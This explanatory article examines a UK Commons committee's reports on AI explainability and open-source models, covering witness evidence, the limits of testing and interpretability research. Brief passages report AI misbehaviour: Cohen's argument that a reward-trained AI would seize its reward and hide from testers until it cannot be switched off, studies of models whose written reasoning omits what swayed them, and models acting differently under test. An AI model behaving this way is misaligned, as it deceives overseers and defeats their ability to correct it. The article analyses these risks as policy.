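# The black box and open-source challenges in the Commons science committee's reports on AI governance

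## What are the black box and open-source challenges?

The black box and open-source challenges are two of twelve problems that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of British MPs, identified when it studied how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The black box challenge is that nobody can fully explain how some AI models get from an input to an output, which is difficult for laws and regulators that expect reasons for a decision. The open-source challenge is whether the parts of an AI model should be available to anyone who wants them or only to the company that built it. The committee named both challenges in its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023), and proposed an answer to each in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (May 2024).

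### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs who scrutinise the work of government, in this case the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It takes evidence and makes recommendations, but cannot make law. Ministers must reply to its recommendations but need not follow them. When this committee finished its work on AI, it had six Conservative members, four Labour and one from the Scottish National Party.

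Greg Clark, the Conservative MP for Tunbridge Wells and a former business secretary and science minister, chaired the committee from 11 October 2022 to 30 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Greg Clark*. Times Higher Education reported that he had also chaired it from January 2020 until July 2022, when he left for a cabinet post in the last weeks of Boris Johnson's government, and that he came back as the only nominee.

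The committee launched its inquiry into AI on 20 October 2022, nine days after his return. It wanted to know how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and whether the government's plans were good enough. The committee's description of the inquiry, on UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, listed "unexplained decision-making" among its worries, so the black box problem was on the agenda from the start. The description did not mention open source. Written evidence was due by 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within a week of that deadline, making AI a far more prominent subject than it had been when the MPs chose it.

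The committee received over 100 written submissions and questioned 33 witnesses in person, 24 of them before its interim report of 31 August 2023. The government's response, published as the committee's *First Special Report* (2023), followed on 16 November, two weeks after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Regulators and ministers gave evidence that autumn, and the last session was in December. The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, shortly before Parliament dissolved, and addressed it to the next government. Clark did not stand again in the election, as Research Professional News (2024) reported. The new Labour government's response appeared in the committee's *1st Special Report* (2025) on 10 January 2025.

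The twelve challenges are bias, privacy, the faking of people's words and images, access to data, access to computing power, the black box, open source, copyright, liability for harm, employment, international coordination, and the possibility that AI threatens human life. The committee did not rank them in 2023, but by 2024 it thought the black box was perhaps the most far-reaching. It offered its answers only as a "starter for ten", a British quiz-show phrase for an opening attempt.

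### How a black box arises

One of the committee's witnesses, Manish Patel of Jiva.ai, described an algorithm his firm had developed to recognise possible prostate cancer in MRI scans. There are two quite different ways to build such an algorithm.

A programmer could work with a radiologist to write rules, such as one that flags any patch of tissue darker and wider than set limits. If the program flags a scan, anyone who can read the code can find the rule responsible, and the programmer can change it if it is bad.

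The other way is to train a neural network, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and most of today's leading AI. A neural network consists of layers of small arithmetic units, which engineers call neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the brightness values of the scan in the first layer and the outputs of the previous layer after that. The w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number, and f is a simple fixed step, such as turning any negative total into zero. The last layer gives a score for how likely cancer is.

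At first the weights are random and the scores are useless. The developers then run scans whose diagnoses they already know through the network. After each batch, a training program measures how far the scores were from the correct answers, calculates which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. After many thousands of rounds, the scores are good. People chose the scans and wrote the training program, but nobody wrote a rule for spotting cancer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models of this kind learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions".

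A very small network would still be readable. Suppose it had two inputs, the darkness of a patch and its width, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score was 0.7 × darkness + 0.2 × width. A doctor could see that darkness counts for more. Adding layers makes a network harder to read, because a weight deep inside a large network multiplies a quantity that already blends hundreds of other blends, and there may be no word for what that quantity measures. Bengio and colleagues give the example of image models whose early layers pick up edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. That is encouraging, but the training procedure doesn't force the combinations to match any concept that a radiologist would use.

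Secrecy and unexplainability are separate problems, though they are easily confused because both are called a lack of transparency. The hospital may have all of the network's numbers on its own computer, but the network is still a black box because the hospital cannot translate those numbers into reasons. Publishing the numbers would not provide that translation, though it would let more people try to find one.

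### What would satisfy someone who asks why?

Suppose the network flags a man's scan and he asks for the reason.

The patient might want the system to explain its score. A diagnosis network that produces only a score cannot do this. A language model could, and might write that there is a dark area on the left side of the gland. But that explanation comes from the same sort of calculation as the score, and the patient cannot tell from reading it whether it accurately describes what drove the score or is merely plausible.

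The hospital's physicist is more likely to want an outsider's account of how the network works. She would want to know whether the score depends on the tissue or on a faint mark that the cancer clinic's scanner leaves in the corner of its images. If most of the cancer scans in the training data came from that clinic, the mark would be an excellent predictor of cancer, and training would have rewarded the network for using it. She can alter the image and see how the score changes, or she can study the activity inside the network, which is called interpretability research.

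A regulator may accept proof that the system performs well, which requires output testing. Suppose the network is tested on 1,000 scans from men who have since had a biopsy, 100 of whom had cancer. If it flags 95 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 healthy men (invented figures), it has caught 95% of the cancers with a 5% false alarm rate, and about two in three of the 140 men it flagged have cancer. A tester can calculate these rates without knowing anything about the network's weights. However, the man still learns only the odds, not the reason for his result. And if all 1,000 scans came from the same clinic, a network that relied on the scanner's mark would pass the test and then fail at the next hospital.

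Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI: pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They also report that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, so for now a regulator cannot simply examine those workings when tests are inadequate.

### What can be open or closed

The openness of ordinary software depends mostly on its source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. A developer who publishes that code under a permissive licence has published the program. An AI model has more parts, and its developer can release some and keep others private.

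There is also code, some for training the model and some for running it. The code that runs the cancer network might be a few hundred lines long, mostly instructions to multiply and add, and could be nearly identical to the code for a network that sorts holiday photographs. The weights alone make the network a cancer detector. Somebody who has the weights and the running code can use the model on their own machine, or train it further for a new purpose or to remove its safeguards. With only the code, they would have to train a model from scratch, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of that at hundreds of millions of US dollars for a leading general-purpose system.

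The training data is the scans and diagnoses or, for a language model, an enormous quantity of text. Outsiders with access to it can check whether some group of patients is missing or whose copyrighted work the developer used. If they also have the training code and enough computing power, they can try to rebuild the model. Finally, the licence sets out what people may legally do with the files they have downloaded.

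An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open source in the strict sense requires much more. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024, some months after the committee had finished. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the code used for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. The data itself can stay private in some cases, a compromise that was contested. Bengio and colleagues note that people still disagree about which components an open-source model must include and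 whether any restrictions on use are acceptable.

Developers could download the weights of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and many people called the models open source. But the committee's final report noted that Meta did not let other developers use Llama to train their own generative AI models, and that any app developer with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a commercial licence, which Meta could refuse. The models are open-weight, but these restrictions alone stop them from being open source, regardless of the training data, because an open-source model must be free to use for any purpose.

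### How the committee's wording changed

Both reports introduce each challenge with a one-sentence statement. The committee used these statements to describe problems in 2023 and to take positions on them in 2024.

| | Interim report, August 2023 | Final report, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Some AI models and tools "cannot explain why they produce a particular result", which makes transparency requirements hard to meet. | The workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable". Accept this, and concentrate on "interrogating and verifying their outputs". |
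| Open source | Compulsory openness of code may help transparency and innovation. Proprietary code may concentrate market power, but may also allow "more dependable regulation of harms". | "Open" or "closed" is the wrong question. What matters is whether the market is "sufficiently diverse and competitive" to meet growing demand. |

The committee's discussion of the black box changed in subject as well as tone between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, the committee wrote that an AI tool cannot explain its own reasons. In 2024, it wrote about whether outsiders can explain how a model works, gave up on such explanations for some models, and recommended proof of performance instead. That may be sensible, but it does not solve the problem as the committee first described it, because test results do not help satisfy a rule that entitles a patient to a reason.

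"Will remain" is also a bold forecast about science. The expert paper the committee cited in support, prepared for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, described what researchers "currently" could not do. Elsewhere in the final report the committee was sometimes more careful, and its overall position is softer than the headline. Near the start of the summary it wrote that a model's reasoning "may be strictly unknowable", though the list of challenges at the end of the summary repeats the headline word for word. In its recommendation, it asked regulators to put output testing first while still trying to establish how models arrive at their results.

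The subject of the open-source sentence changed more between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 version presents a trade-off, with harm on one side. The 2024 headline is about competition, and harm appears in the paragraphs below it.

The committee also made a smaller change, which it did not point out, to how it described the open-source dispute. The interim report described a dispute over whether "the code used to run AI models and tools" should be freely available. The final report, citing the same paragraphs in a footnote, described a dispute over "the code, training data and weights". The later wording is better, and the difference would matter a good deal in a statute. If the law required developers to publish only their code, a company could comply fully by releasing its few hundred lines of multiplication and addition, while keeping the weights and revealing almost nothing. If the law restricted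 only the release of code for safety reasons, it would not stop people from running the model, since anyone who had the weights and knew the model's design could write new code.

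## Can an AI system be regulated without knowing how it reaches its outputs?

The committee thought it could, provided that regulators test the outputs hard enough. Its witnesses disagreed about how much explanation to demand, and their positions in the transcripts are more qualified than the few lines the interim report took from them suggest.

### What the witnesses wanted explained

Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1970s, called the idea that AI systems will inevitably be black boxes "a counsel of despair". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted this in its interim report, which makes him seem to insist on explanations. He was milder in the full exchange, published in the *Oral evidence* (2023) of 22 February under the committee's earlier name, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Shadbolt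 wanted systems to reveal "some of the processes" behind their outputs. When Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked whether people could understand everything happening inside the machines, he answered that large models are statistical by nature and some indeterminacy will always remain. He recommended learning from civil aviation, which puts its software through extraordinary testing. The committee eventually recommended a similar combination of partial explanations and serious tests.

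Andrew Hopkins, the founder of the drug discovery company Exscientia, said his firm's systems were not black boxes. If a chemist asks why the software has proposed a molecule, the company can trace the proposal back to the data behind it, such as results suggesting that a certain design avoids a side effect. Hopkins thought explainability depends on a system's architecture, so developers who want it must plan for it from the start. Greg Clark, the chair, saw a tension, since the software was meant to do what human minds cannot. Hopkins replied that the search covers billions of possibilities, but tracing one result back is a much smaller job.

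Clark then pointed out that some medicines work although nobody knows how. According to UK Parliament's transcript of 8 March 2023, Hopkins agreed that a company seeking approval for a drug must show that it works but need not show how. This exchange contains an early form of the answer the committee gave in May 2024, but the interim report left it out.

Exscientia is also an unusually easy case. It trains its systems on laboratory results that its own scientists can look up, whereas a language model is trained on much of the internet. Its chemists also make and test the compounds the software proposes, so a bad prediction wastes laboratory time before it can harm a patient. They make and test about 250 compounds per project, compared with the 2,500 the industry usually needs.

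The Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued that greater explainability would increase public trust in AI. It probably would, but so would a plausible false explanation, so this is a good argument only for explanations that somebody has checked.

The AI and Digital Healthcare Group, a team of researchers and clinicians in Birmingham, told the committee that other parts of medicine were already "relatively black box". They considered explainability desirable but not essential for a treatment proven to be safe and effective. Drugs are a good comparison up to a point, but a tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while a network that reads scans may do worse when the hospital buys a different scanner.

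Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, imagined an AI that tries to stop climate change by quietly getting rid of cows, and asked whether a human could monitor such a system's actions without seeing its reasoning. Adrian Joseph, BT Group's chief data and AI officer, thought a human could, and in an aside called the human brain the ultimate black box. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, took up his comparison and argued that regulation cannot wait for research on explainable AI, so auditors should test and simulate the systems that nobody can explain.

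The opacity of human brains is a poor precedent for accepting opaque AI systems. A patient can question a doctor, and colleagues can check the diagnosis against their own experience. One doctor's bad habit also mostly stays with that doctor, whereas fifty hospitals that install the same network all get the same flaw.

Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, gave an answer that depended on how the AI is used. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 25 January, he said that AI might play some role in parole decisions, but only with human supervision and some framework for explaining them. He would disallow other uses outright. This seems the most sensible position that anyone put to the MPs, because a prisoner kept in prison by a bad score has a strong claim to know why, while a chemist who gets a bad suggestion can try another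 molecule.

### Regulating the design instead

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, gave evidence beside Osborne and proposed regulating how models are produced. He doubted that regulators could learn much about how a finished model reaches its outputs by inspecting it. But people choose and understand the algorithm that produces the model, he argued, so regulators could ban dangerous designs without deciphering the model itself. The interim report's section on the black box did not mention this proposal.

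Cohen worried about systems much more capable than people. He argued that just as a dog trained with treats behaves well only until it finds the treat cupboard, a powerful enough AI trained by reward would seize control of the reward rather than earn it. He wanted rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents" that use a learned model of the world, but not for systems that only make predictions.

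Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, asked whether repeatable results could replace explanations. Cohen said they could in some settings, but a batch of tests would not help much against a catastrophic failure. He argued that a system far cleverer than its testers would avoid raising any alarm while they could still switch it off. If he is right, the committee's answer would not protect against the worst failures.

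However, Cohen's alternative needs a clear line between planning and prediction. A month later, Hugh Milward of Microsoft told the committee that he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was, and that Microsoft was not developing one. The line has since become harder to draw, because developers now train language models to predict text and then use rewards to turn them into agents that carry out long tasks. A rule aimed at the systems Cohen considers dangerous could therefore cover much of the industry's main product.

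### Are better models harder to explain?

The interim report asserted that the better an AI model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. If that is true, every demand for an explanation reduces accuracy, which in medicine could lead to deaths. The report's footnote for the claim cites only a written submission from Burges Salmon, a law firm.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had argued the opposite four years earlier in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She called the trade-off a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful items such as age or number of past offences. When such data are well prepared, she wrote, complicated models often do no better than simple ones. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending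 and that may draw on more than 130 factors. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences, which a defendant could read in less than a minute, predicted rearrest about as accurately.

Rudin also distrusted explanations added to a black box afterwards. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the black box. Because the match is imperfect, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

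Rudin's case is weaker for images, although she described readable image models that had done well, and weaker still for language, where no readable model comes close to a large neural network. So Burges Salmon's generalisation may hold for chatbots but not for parole scores. Rudin suggested a rule that would allow for this difference by barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She also proposed a milder rule, requiring anyone who sells a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The committee's answer to the black box challenge includes neither idea, though the milder one would be a light burden and would show regulators when a black box was no more accurate than a model they could understand.

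### The committee's argument

The final report starts from the claim that the reasoning of some neural networks may be unknowable. It supports this by quoting the expert paper for the Seoul summit and a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which described large language models as "very complex and poorly understood". The MPs added that future models will very likely also be too complex to explain, but this assumes that the tools for studying models will not improve enough to keep up.

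They then claimed that most public policy, and the scientific method itself, rely on seeing and checking the reasons for a conclusion, and so they called the challenge "paradigm-shifting". Clark's own question to Hopkins is a good reply. Medicine has long accepted drugs on the evidence of trials without knowing how they work, and that hardly makes it unscientific. The shift is much greater for courts and benefits offices, where giving reasons is part of treating a person fairly.

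The rest of the argument is that a model may predict very well even if it is unexplained, and that it may be too powerful and complex for a human to supervise. The committee concluded that regulation must account for "the impossibility of total explainability", and so should prioritise output testing.

But neither Shadbolt nor Hopkins had asked for total explainability. A patient wants to know whether his score came from the tissue or from a mark left by the scanner, and a researcher might be able to answer that without understanding much else about the network. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and insurers, told the committee that more complex models would need a greater focus on both testing and explainability.

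Clark gave a narrower and better reason when the report came out. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, he said that biases "may not be detectable in the construction of models", so people must test the outputs for unacceptable consequences. In its final report, the committee therefore asked for robust, independent testing before deployment. It also asked developers and deployers to publish statistics on bias in their outputs, much as companies publish their gender pay gaps.

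### What tests can prove

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that failures are rarer than p must run enough tests to push that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 100 takes about 300 tests without a failure. Showing that they are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. A service that meets the one in 10,000 limit could still produce nearly 100 failures a year if it handles a million cases annually.

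Bias is harder to rule out by testing, because fewer of the tests cover each group. If a system passes 1,000 tests, the tester can be confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of cases overall. If only 50 of those tests involved black patients, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate for them is below about 6%.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, which people disputed in one case the committee had heard about. The National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software that the Metropolitan Police uses and found that it was biased against black people when the threshold for declaring a match was low. Nobody had to understand the network to discover this. Tony Mansfield of the laboratory told the MPs that he believed the police did not use such low thresholds. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, said that the risk arose below 0.6 and that the force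 had gone as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. The police reported no false alerts from six deployments in 2023, but how reassuring that is depends on how many faces the cameras scanned. No false alerts among 3,000 faces, for example, would show only that the false alert rate was below one in 1,000.

Shadbolt's aviation example can support either answer. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and proving that by testing alone would take three billion hours. They therefore also examine how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software, which nobody can yet do in the same way for a neural network.

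Tests are most useful when they reveal an ability. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, so a regulator now knows that models can do this. The result does not show why these models succeeded where the earlier one failed, or whether they would attempt such a thing unasked. Models may also behave differently when they recognise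 a test.

Testers also need access to models, and in its final report the committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release. Clark wanted the next government to name them. The government replied in January 2025 that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive, according to Tom Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*. It promised legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing, and Wiggin's *Governance of AI* adds that work was continuing on agreements for testing before and after release. Britain still has no dedicated AI act. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come first. The institute does not certify AI systems, and Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*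 notes that it has said it would not designate any system as "safe".

### Looking inside, and asking the model

Asking a language model for its reasons may not solve the problem as the committee first put it in 2023, because the reasons it gives can be false. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, and the models began to favour A on new questions. In another experiment the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 of the models' explanations for their wrong answers, and only one mentioned what had swayed the model.

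Newer models that reason at length before answering did better, but still poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Developers have since replaced these models, but a regulator would want to see the same experiment on the new ones before relying on their written reasoning.

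These researchers found out what the answers depended on by changing the input and watching the output. Testing outputs can therefore partly explain them, which the committee tends to obscure by contrasting explaining with testing. The hospital physicist who alters a scan and watches the score is using the same method, without examining the network's inner workings.

Interpretability research, which opens the black box, has made progress since 2024. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued against the standard view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) likewise found that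 a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This makes the parts of a network easier to interpret than most researchers had thought, but researchers are still far from knowing how millions of parts combine to produce one answer.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this had proved difficult, and that the team would turn to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and tools that do this already help Anthropic monitor models in use, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. So the committee was right, at least for now, to doubt that models could be explained completely, and Shadbolt was right that researchers could get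 some explanation.

### The person who reviews the decision

The final report's summary warned that a "human in the loop" may be unable to cope with a model's power and complexity. Yet paragraph 161 says that trained humans should always review and verify algorithmic decisions that affect people's rights, such as those on insurance or recruitment. The committee did not explain how this review could be a safeguard if the model may overwhelm the reviewer. Osborne had already warned the committee that organisations could get around the rules by using a "human dummy" to rubber-stamp the machine's decisions.

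The two passages are compatible if the reviewer looks for independent evidence instead of trying to follow the model's reasoning. A doctor who cannot audit a million weights can still order a biopsy, and a recruiter can read the CV. These checks take time, and an organisation that bought the system to save time will be tempted to skip them.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced new rules for significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and these took effect in February 2026. An organisation that makes such a decision must give the people affected information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The rules are stricter where a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, but the new safeguards do not expressly entitle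 anyone to the reason for their own result. The safeguards apply only where meaningful human involvement is missing, so an organisation can avoid them if it manages to pass off a token human check as a real review.

Whittaker reports that the government's reply to the committee dealt with explainability together with the other challenges and pointed to measures such as the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of AI systems in the public sector. According to Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, the government had said in 2018 that too much emphasis on transparency could deter AI development, and that transparency might be prohibitively difficult to achieve for deep learning.

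A register shows people that a public body uses an algorithm. The UKRI TAS Hub, a research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, argued in *AI regulation*, its submission to an earlier government consultation, that people also need a justification when a decision directly affects their life or livelihood, so that they can appeal. The same researchers found that explanations can worsen performance when the people using them differ in expertise, so regulators would have to test the explanations too.

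## Why did the committee decline to choose between open and closed AI?

The committee thought that a healthy market would offer both open and closed models, so the government did not need to favour either. It was probably right to refuse a single rule for every model. But its reason was about competition, while the most serious objection to open release is that a developer cannot take back a model's published weights from people who use them to cause harm.

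### The evidence on each side

In its interim report of August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee devoted three paragraphs to the dispute between open and closed AI. Part of the case for openness came from evidence to its own inquiry. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, wrote that open source lowers the barriers to developing AI, and that the ability to build and use AI should not belong to "a narrow few". Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor who works on machine learning in medicine, told the committee on 8 March 2023, when it was still the Science and Technology Committee, that where AI uses sensitive personal data, as in healthcare, the authorities should encourage open-source platforms that outsiders can inspect and that have passed robust safety tests. The committee also quoted a published report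 by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, which said that open-source innovation "underpins the entire Internet".

The case for keeping models closed came entirely from published sources. The committee took the worry about misleading content from an article in Wired. It also quoted OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the report, citing "the competitive landscape and safety implications". Finally, the committee quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who told The Verge, a technology news site, that models were becoming more potent and that at some point it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with them.

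The MPs had questioned executives from Microsoft and Google in person but did not cite them on secrecy. So nobody they cited in defence of secrecy had answered their questions about it. That is a pity, because OpenAI's two reasons, safety and competition, needed to be considered separately. Knowing how large GPT-4 is would not let a criminal run it. A full account of its training might help a wealthy rival build something similar, but OpenAI could have given that account to a regulator in confidence.

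Sutskever's worry applies better to the weights, since anyone who has them can run the model without the developer monitoring how they use it. But he was talking about what models would be able to do "at some point", so even if he was right, that is no reason to withhold the weights of weak models.

The Tony Blair Institute's comparison with the internet is only partly convincing. Free software let small companies build things they could not otherwise have afforded, and free models can do the same. But programmers can read and correct the internet's open code, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network's weights.

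### What a hospital could learn from an open model

This limits van der Schaar's proposal but does not defeat it. A hospital that has the weights of the prostate cancer network can run it on its own computers, so its patients' scans never leave the building. Its physicist can run as many tests as she likes on exactly the version the doctors use, and study the network's internal activity. If the developer offered only an online service, she could still alter a scan and watch the score change, but the developer could limit her tests or replace the model halfway through them.

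Hospitals could also pool their results. If one hospital runs 50 tests on black patients, it can only show that the failure rate is below about 6%. Twenty hospitals that each run 50 tests with the same weights have 1,000 tests, which can lower that limit to 0.3%, provided that their patients and scanners are similar enough to combine the results.

Even with the code and weights, a patient would not know why a neural network flagged his scan. Van der Schaar asked for robust testing as well as inspection, and a hospital would need those tests however much the developer published.

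Sensitive data is also a reason for caution about open release. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) lists regurgitating private data as a continuing fault of language models. If a medical model has memorised parts of patients' records, publishing its weights lets anyone make unlimited attempts to extract them. A developer could instead give the weights to hospitals and approved inspectors under contract, which would preserve most of the benefit for testing.

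### Clark's questions to the minister

When the Bletchley Park summit closed on 2 November 2023, Greg Clark complained that it had dealt with only one of his committee's twelve challenges. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), he listed problems that needed immediate attention, including "the urgent question" of whether the law should require models to be open source or proprietary.

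He put it to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, on 13 December. The committee's transcript shows that he came to it from a discussion of the power of large companies. Graham Stringer had told her about academics at Harvard who feared that a few very clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan disagreed, pointing out that the companies had volunteered for safety testing. Clark replied that they would say that, and that established companies tend to block the path for others. He also asked how her department could cope when the largest companies had many times more people trying to influence it than it had to respond. About 120 of the department's roughly 2,000 staff worked in dedicated AI teams.

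Clark then said that some very large companies thought open-source access so dangerous that only trusted providers should have it, while other big companies thought the government might even need to make open-source access compulsory. His remarks came straight after the exchange about established companies, which may help explain why the committee later treated openness as a question of competition.

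Donelan thought the debate was too binary. She agreed with Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, that the level of concern should depend on what a model can do. Clark pressed her again, suggesting that a government that called itself pro-innovation would presumably lean towards open source. Donelan said that the government was not against open source, and that it could help with innovation, equality and the concentration of power, but she repeated that a model's capability was what mattered.

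Donelan's answer is better than either extreme, but it is incomplete. To use it, a government must be able to measure what a model can do, set a limit beyond which it will object to release, and have the legal power to enforce the objection. The AI Safety Institute could do some of the measuring if developers gave it access. Donelan didn't name a limit, and she had told the MPs earlier that morning that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. She expected the next generation of models within six months and said that passing a law takes about a year.

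### The committee's answer

In its final report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee observed that the debate had intensified. Google and OpenAI were keeping their most advanced models proprietary, while Meta had made Llama 2 and Llama 3 more openly available. The MPs concluded that some companies will always want to keep parts of their products to themselves, and that a healthy market should be diverse enough to support both approaches. They thought the market was already that diverse, because investors were funding developers of all types.

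The committee also advised public bodies to buy whichever models are "best suited to the task", but it did not say how a buyer should weigh the competing considerations. A hospital might choose open weights because it wants to keep its scans in the building, or to go on using a model after the supplier has withdrawn it. It might instead choose a closed model because it wants the supplier to monitor and repair it.

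The MPs cited in support the Competition and Markets Authority, which had stressed the importance of a range of open and closed models. They also cited the Lords committee, which thought a combination would benefit Britain most because of the country's strength in medium-sized businesses.

The peers had examined the question more thoroughly. They reproduced Solaiman's scale of six levels of release, from models that never leave the company, through staged releases and online services, to fully open models. As access widens, outsiders can audit a model more easily, but the developer has less control over its risks. The scale supports Donelan's complaint about binary thinking, and policymakers could use it to ask for a particular level of access instead of choosing between fully open and fully closed models.

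The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also heard from Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that publishes image models. He said that weak past action on digital competition had left "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He wanted open innovation and competition in AI to become an explicit policy objective. The committee recommended making competition an explicit objective, but declined to back open models over closed ones. It was aware that commercial interests partly shaped witnesses' evidence.

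The peers attached conditions to this neutrality. They wanted the government to review the security implications of open models quickly, and they wanted to protect only "low-risk" providers of such models. They also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models because they thought it would be naive to rely on a few companies' voluntary commitments. In their section on open source, the MPs quoted the peers' sentence about a combination of models but left out these conditions.

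### Does investment prove that the market is diverse?

In paragraph 175 of the final report, the committee treated the volume of investment in different types of developer as evidence of a diverse market. But in paragraph 159, it had written that a small group of leading developers was building the most advanced models and reaping the benefits, and that their potential dominance was "arguably to the detriment of free and open competition". It also reported a warning from Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the Competition and Markets Authority, that the leading developers held strong positions in the critical ingredients of AI and controlled important routes to customers.

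The total amount invested cannot settle this question. Suppose investors put £10 billion into twelve developers, some open and some closed. Each might receive about £830 million, or two might receive £4.5 billion each while the other ten share £1 billion. Either way, the total is the same and both types of developer receive money. Investors may even pay more for a company because they expect it to dominate.

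Many companies can also use AI while only a few make the models they depend on. The Lords committee put the number of AI companies in Britain at around 3,170, about 60% of them micro-businesses, and expected only a small proportion to build large language models. It cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that developing a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years. Most companies would therefore have to build on someone else's model. Even the leading laboratories were not fully independent, since OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and Anthropic had relationships with Amazon and Google.

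Llama is an awkward example of diversity because Meta's licence forbids people to use the model to build a rival. Meta's release of Llama gave a great many businesses a capable model, but the committee itself, citing the news site TechCrunch, described the licence terms as a safeguard against competitors. The committee did not consider how much competition an open model provides under such terms.

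### Harm in a competitive market

Even a perfectly competitive market would not address the harm AI can do. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, told the committee that people were using AI tools to generate such images, and that most of these tools were open source. It wanted more regulatory oversight of open-source models and their data before the models were released, and it wanted developers of proprietary models to build in safeguards. More competition among image generators would not help with this and could make it worse, because an offender needs only one model without safeguards.

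The committee neither accepted nor rejected the foundation's proposal. Its only recommendation on harm in this section was that the government explain how it would give the police and regulators enough resources to deal with harmful and illegal AI content. They need the resources, particularly since nobody can recall models that offenders have already downloaded. But the police usually act after somebody has made the images, whereas the foundation wanted to stop developers from releasing models that can make them.

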